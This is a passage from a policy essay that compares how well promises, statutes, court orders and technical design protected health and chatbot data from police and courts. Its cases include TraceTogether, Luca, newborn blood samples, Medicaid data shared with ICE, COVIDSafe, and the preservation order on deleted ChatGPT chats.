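Suppose the company has promised in Teresa's receipt to erase item 4127 by November 2, but on October 20 a judge orders it to stop deleting anything. The company has to obey the judge. Courts, police forces and other agencies often have legal powers that override limits on purpose and retention, and even CDC's standards allow disclosure where another law requires it. How well the public health rules have protected data against those powers therefore matters to anyone who wants to copy them.

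### Contact tracing and the police

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Singapore released TraceTogether, an app that exchanged codes with nearby phones by Bluetooth. Each phone kept the codes for 25 days. A user who tested positive uploaded them so that the health ministry could find people who had been close by. The government promised to use the data only for contact tracing, according to the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*, but no statute made the promise binding.

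By January 2021, nearly 80 percent of residents were using the TraceTogether app or a token that did the same job. That month, a junior minister, Tan, told Parliament that the police could obtain TraceTogether data under the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC), which lets them demand any data for a criminal investigation (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question*). Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?* reports that Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister who had promised otherwise, admitted he "had not thought of the CPC" when he made the promise. The police had already used the data in a murder investigation, according to the consultancy IIS Partners.

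Another minister, K Shanmugam, defended the power by asking how a murder victim's family would react if the police ignored evidence on a TraceTogether token. Most people would probably want the police to look, but the government could have considered such cases before telling people that the data had only one use.

In February 2021, the government brought in an urgent law that limited the use of personal contact tracing data to contact tracing, except for investigations and trials concerning seven categories of serious offense (Smart Nation Singapore, *Key Legislative Amendments in COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) Act*). Users got more protection than they'd had in January, when the police could use the data for any crime, but less than the government had originally promised. When Singapore shut the system down in 2023, it deleted the identifiable data except for records from the murder case.

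From the start, German federal law allowed only health authorities to access data from Luca, an app for checking in at restaurants and bars. Luca recorded each customer's name, address, telephone number and length of stay, according to The Local's *German police under fire for using Covid tracing app to find witnesses* (2022), and encrypted the data.

In November 2021, a man fell to his death after leaving a restaurant in Mainz. Police looking for witnesses persuaded the local health authority to release the details of 21 people. 9to5Mac's *Contact tracing app data misused by police* (2022) reports that the authorities apparently faked an infection at the restaurant to get the data. Encryption did not prevent this because the system was designed to let the health authority unlock the records, and it did so for the wrong reason.

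The prosecutors later conceded that there had been "no legal basis" for the request, according to The National's *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (2022). They expressed regret and said they would stop using the data. The statute helped by giving critics a clear rule to cite, but only after the police had received the details of 21 people. Politicians also worried about the effect on trust, and DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022) reports warnings that the case would help groups opposed to all pandemic restrictions.

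### Blood samples kept after the test

American hospitals prick nearly every newborn's heel and send a few drops of dried blood to a state laboratory, which tests for rare but treatable diseases. Some blood is usually left over. Parents may know about the test, but several states kept the leftover blood for years without asking them.

Texas began storing newborns' blood samples indefinitely in 2002. Five parents sued in 2009, and the state agreed to destroy more than five million samples. Journalists then discovered that Texas had also given about 800 samples to a military laboratory that was building a DNA database to help identify missing people. The state had told parents very little, so it had broken no clear promise. A 2011 law requires a parent's consent before the state may keep a sample for research beyond two years.

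Michigan keeps samples for up to 100 years and since 2010 has asked parents for consent to use them in research. Parents sued there too, and in 2022 the state agreed to destroy about three million older samples. A federal judge then ruled that keeping blood without proper consent was unconstitutional, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in 2025. The reversal fits *Whalen*, in which the Supreme Court also left the limits on a state health database mostly to the state.

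In 2021, police in New Jersey used a subpoena to get a child's blood sample from the newborn screening laboratory. They suspected the child's father of a sexual assault committed in 1996 but apparently lacked the evidence for a warrant to take his DNA, which is harder to get than a subpoena. The state's public defender exposed the practice in a 2022 lawsuit. In 2024, New Jersey cut the time it keeps samples from 23 years to two years in most cases.

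The child's sample was about nine years old when the police got it. Under a two-year limit, the laboratory would have had nothing to hand over. This case supports a retention schedule more clearly than any other here, although the state adopted its schedule only after the harm became public.

Like Teresa's chats, the samples also contained information about someone else. The child's blood was evidence about the father, who had given the laboratory nothing. If a court obtained Teresa's chats, it would also obtain Paul's diagnosis, and probably nobody would tell him.

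### Medicaid records and immigration enforcement

Medicaid is the American public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Its records are kept to run the program, not to track disease, but a similar purpose limit protected them. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, had a long-standing policy of using patients' information only to run its health programs. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had said since at least 2013 that it would not use the data to find people to deport. Both agencies published these policies, and patients relied on them.

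In June 2025, CMS began giving the data to ICE. A formal agreement in July opened records on more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. Twenty states obtained an injunction in August. Judge Vince Chhabria found that the agencies had probably acted unlawfully by dropping a policy people relied on without thinking the change through (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). He didn't find that sharing the data was unlawful in itself.

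The agencies then put their reasons in writing, and people living in the country unlawfully lost most of the protection. Under a federal statute, information in any agency's records about the identity and location of noncitizens "shall be made available" to immigration officials on request. In December, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore allowed CMS to share six details about people in this group: citizenship, immigration status, address, telephone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. It barred CMS from sharing anything else from the states that had sued, including medical records and any data on citizens or permanent residents.

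Chhabria had noted in August that it was "not clear that CMS could maintain such a policy" against the immigration department's wishes. CMS may have spent years making a promise it had no power to make. Singapore's government made much the same mistake. In both countries, an older, more general law already gave someone else a right to the data.

The narrower limit didn't hold well either. CMS had said it would share the minimum required information, but on January 7, 2026, nine days after the order, it sent ICE a dataset covering millions of people, including many in the country legally. A separate dataset on refugees in Minnesota included American citizens. The government agreed in April to stop using the data for a time, according to Law360's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, and Chhabria paused the sharing in late May.

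LAist's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) describes what happened when ICE tried to delete the January dataset:

1. CMS accidentally sent the same file again while sharing data from states outside the lawsuit, and ICE staff deleted it.
2. A wider search the next day found that about six users still had the January copy.
3. An ICE official told the court that it was technically difficult to be sure every version had been found.
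4. The states learned that ICE had also given the data to Palantir, whose software shows agents the addresses of people who may be deported.
5. Asked for proof that Palantir had deleted its copy, the government replied that the file had been shared in a Microsoft Teams chat and removed from it.

Palantir confirmed that the dataset had been purged, and ICE said it had made no law enforcement use of the file that CMS sent by mistake. Outsiders can't check either statement.

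The litigation continues. On September 3, Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have data on people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He did not decide whether ICE may have data on people brought to the country as children or those with temporary protected status, and he told the two sides to agree on terms.

The address was the most dangerous item in these records. A rule that protects a diagnosis but releases an address protects most patients fairly well, but does almost nothing for someone who fears a visit from ICE. State officials and healthcare providers told the court that immigrants were leaving Medicaid and avoiding care out of fear. People who stay away from a clinic because of the address on file don't benefit from the rest of the record being confidential.

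### Designs that held better

Australia wrote its limits into law within weeks of releasing its contact tracing app, COVIDSafe, in April 2020. The law made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to collect, use or disclose the app's data for almost anything except contact tracing. It overrode other laws, so police couldn't rely on their general powers, as police in Singapore had. It also required the government to delete the central data once the app was no longer needed. No Australian police force is known to have used COVIDSafe data in an ordinary investigation.

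A comparison within Australia suggests that the COVIDSafe law made a difference. Western Australia had a separate app for checking in at shops and restaurants, SafeWA, which the law didn't cover. The state's police obtained SafeWA data while investigating a murder, and in June 2021 the state passed its own law to stop them.

But COVIDSafe's law had an easy test, because the database held so little data that the police had hardly any reason to want it. When Australia retired the app in 2022, fewer than 800 users had uploaded their data. The app had cost about A$21 million and found two infected people whom ordinary contact tracing had missed. The strict law probably wasn't to blame for these results, because the app worked poorly on iPhones and Australia had few infections at the time.

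Apple and Google reduced what there was to take. Their exposure notification system, which many countries built into their apps, worked like this:

1. Each phone broadcast a random-looking code by Bluetooth and changed it every 10 to 20 minutes.
2. Other phones nearby recorded the codes they received and kept them for about 14 days.
3. A user who tested positive could choose to publish the keys from which the phone had generated its codes.
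4. Every other phone downloaded the published keys, checked them against its own list and warned its owner if there was a match.

In the system used by Germany's official tracing app, the matching took place on the phone, so no health department had a list of who had met whom. Luca, another German app, could supply the names when the Mainz police wanted to know who had been at a restaurant. 9to5Mac points out that the police couldn't have misused the official app's system in the same way, since it didn't record locations.

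The police could still have seized a phone, though they would have learned little from a list of codes. In 2021, researchers also found a flaw in the design that let preinstalled apps on some Android phones read exposure data from a system log. Google released a fix.

This privacy left health departments with less information. They couldn't see who had received a warning, call those people or find out that a dozen infections had started in the same bar. Singapore's government reported that its tools had cut contact tracing from four days to less than a day and a half, partly because officials could do all of this. In April 2021, Apple and Google blocked an update to the app for England and Wales that would have collected the places users had visited, so two American companies were in effect deciding how much an elected government could learn.

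A health tool can still work without a central list. Researchers estimated in *Nature* that the app for England and Wales prevented roughly 280,000 to 590,000 infections in the last three months of 2020. The two figures come from different methods.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The best-known test of ChatGPT's deletion policy began in December 2023, when The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and other publishers followed. The publishers wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and they suspected that users who had obtained articles this way were especially likely to delete the chats. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days.

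In January 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could set deleted chats aside or remove users' identities from them. She was not satisfied with the answers, and on May 13 she ordered OpenAI to keep all output data it would otherwise delete, including data that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete (Wang, *Order*, 2025). District judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data*, 2025).

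If Teresa deleted her chat about gonorrhea at the end of May, OpenAI had to keep it, even though she wasn't a party to the lawsuit and the order wasn't aimed at her. A statutory 30-day limit on deleted chats would also have failed unless the statute addressed litigation, because the order expressly covered data that privacy laws might require OpenAI to delete.

The customers with the most bargaining power again had better protection from the order. OpenAI said that it didn't affect business customers with a zero data retention agreement, because the company never stored their prompts or answers. The court also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise.

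OpenAI's general duty to preserve chats ended in September 2025 under an agreement with the publishers. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep the data it already held, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and continue preserving the output of certain accounts. Chats from those regions were therefore better protected than chats from the United States, but only after more than four months of preservation.

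OpenAI then had to hand over chats, which is more intrusive than keeping them. Wang ordered it to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had offered to search for the conversations that involved the publishers' work and produce only those, which looks much closer to the minimum necessary rule. The court rejected that offer, and the publishers had some reason to distrust a search designed by the company they were suing.

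The first version OpenAI produced, in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 per log. Wang called it unusable, and OpenAI produced a less heavily redacted version in January. Better software would only partly solve this conflict, because conversations are full of details that identify people, and a log without them may no longer show what the user asked. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

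Teresa's chats were probably not in the sample of 20 million. The publishers had asked for conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, and she sent her six messages in 2025.

In July 2026, the news publishers suing OpenAI asked the court to punish it (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and kept deleting after the May order, so that it had to replace more than a million logs in the sample. *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (24matins, 2026) reports that OpenAI rejects the accusations and cites the protection of its users. If the publishers are right, some users got the deletion they had asked for because OpenAI disobeyed a judge, which is not a protection anyone should rely on. The court had still not ruled on the main copyright question in November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs,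 US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

### Demands for one person's chats

Most legal demands concern one person. OpenAI's policy is to require a warrant before giving US police the content of chats, and a judge grants a warrant only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. In October 2025, Forbes reported what seemed to be the first known federal warrant for a user's ChatGPT prompts, in a child abuse investigation. The same month, prosecutors cited a suspect's ChatGPT history when they charged him with starting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. OpenAI reported 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, a small number that has probably grown.

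These are serious crimes, and few people would object. But what counts as a crime varies by place. In 2022, police in Nebraska used a warrant to get a teenager's Facebook messages with her mother about ending a pregnancy, and both were later convicted. Meta could read the messages, so it had to provide them. If Teresa had asked ChatGPT about abortion pills in August and lived in a state that prosecutes such cases, her chat could have been used as evidence too.

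A private opponent would usually ask Teresa herself for the data. If she were fighting an employer over sick leave, its lawyers could demand her relevant chats, and she would have to find them and hand them over. She would have nothing to produce if she had routinely deleted them a year earlier, but a judge could penalize her for deleting them once she expected a lawsuit. An automatic retention period is safer for her than deleting chats when a dispute begins, because it is harder to accuse her of hiding evidence. Storing the memory only on her phone would change whom the police had to approach, since they would need the phone.

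A company may also contact the police on its own initiative. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when users appear to be planning to hurt others, it sends their chats to human reviewers, who may report an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it was not reporting cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy.

The threshold for reporting users to the police is hard to set. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a user in British Columbia over conversations involving gun violence, but decided the case didn't justify telling the police. The following February, that person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI then said it would report such cases more readily. A lower threshold may save lives, but it will also send the police to the homes of more people who were writing fiction or venting. Therapists face the same dilemma, but many American states specify by law when they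 must or may warn a potential victim, while OpenAI sets its own threshold and can change it at will.

### A privilege for conversations with AI

A legal privilege lets a person keep certain conversations, such as those with a lawyer, out of court. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested an "AI privilege" in June 2025, while the company was fighting the preservation order. The guest post *When your AI knows you better than anyone* also recommends that policymakers explore extending such privileges to AI assistants. It proposes combining them with automatic deletion, for example after three months, and public reports on how many outside requests each company receives and obeys.

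The argument for shielding conversations with assistants from courts is that people already confide in assistants as they would in a professional, and may stop asking about their health if a court can read the answers. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in 1996, when it recognized a privilege for psychotherapy in federal courts.

Current law gives little support to a privilege for every chat with an assistant. In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case were not privileged. He reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer and that the defendant couldn't reasonably have expected confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to the authorities. Federal courts don't recognize a general privilege for conversations with doctors either, so such a privilege would give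 Teresa's question to ChatGPT more protection in a federal court than the same question to her doctor.

Such a privilege would also conceal a lot of evidence, since people use assistants to write contracts, plan purchases and sometimes plan crimes. It might benefit OpenAI more than its users. In the copyright case, the chats are evidence against the company. OpenAI could keep them from the people suing it if the privilege belonged to the company, or if the company could invoke it on behalf of millions of users who had never heard of the lawsuit.

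A narrower privilege seems more defensible. It would belong to the user, cover only conversations in which someone seeks help with their health, and have exceptions for threats to others and for lawsuits against the provider. Somebody would still have to sort health chats from the rest, and would sometimes get it wrong. The privilege would also restrict only what a court may see, so it wouldn't stop the company from keeping the chat, training on it or reporting it to the police.

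### What protected the data

| Data | Main protection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether | A minister's promise | The police used the data under an existing power, and a new law then allowed this for serious crimes |
| Luca | A statute and encryption | A health authority gave the police 21 people's details |
| New Jersey blood samples | No effective limit for 23 years | The police obtained a child's sample with a subpoena |
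| Medicaid | Agency policy, later a court order | An older statute overrode part of the policy, and CMS shared more than the order allowed |
| COVIDSafe | A statute with criminal penalties | No known police use |
| Apple and Google's system | A technical limit | There was no central list to ask for |
| Deleted ChatGPT chats | A company policy | A court suspended deletion for more than four months |
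| Zero-retention business data | The absence of the data | The order didn't affect them |

The table has too few cases to establish which protections work best, though it seems to show promises as the weakest and not having the data as the strongest. Most of the cases are known because something went wrong. If a health department refused a police request and the police dropped it, the news probably never reported it. The two systems whose limits held best also had the least data for agencies to obtain, since COVIDSafe held very little and the Apple and Google system stored none centrally. The cases also differ in country, kind of data and level of public attention.

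The pairs of systems from the same country are better evidence. Luca and the official German app operated under the same police and courts, as did COVIDSafe and SafeWA in Western Australia. In each pair, the police got data only from the system with the weaker protection. However, there are only two pairs, and restaurant records were more useful to detectives than Bluetooth codes.

Regardless of how many cases go each way, nobody can hand over a record that doesn't exist. But the order against OpenAI applied to chats the company would have deleted later, so a 30-day deletion period did not protect a chat that was 29 days old when the order arrived. A court could also try to make a company record something it doesn't normally store, though that is a much larger demand than telling it not to delete.

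State health departments could show how often statutes hold by publishing how many subpoenas, warrants and informal requests for identifiable records they receive each year, and how many they refuse, as some technology companies already do. A few years of such reports from 50 states would be a much better guide to Daniel's chances than the handful of scandals that reached the news.
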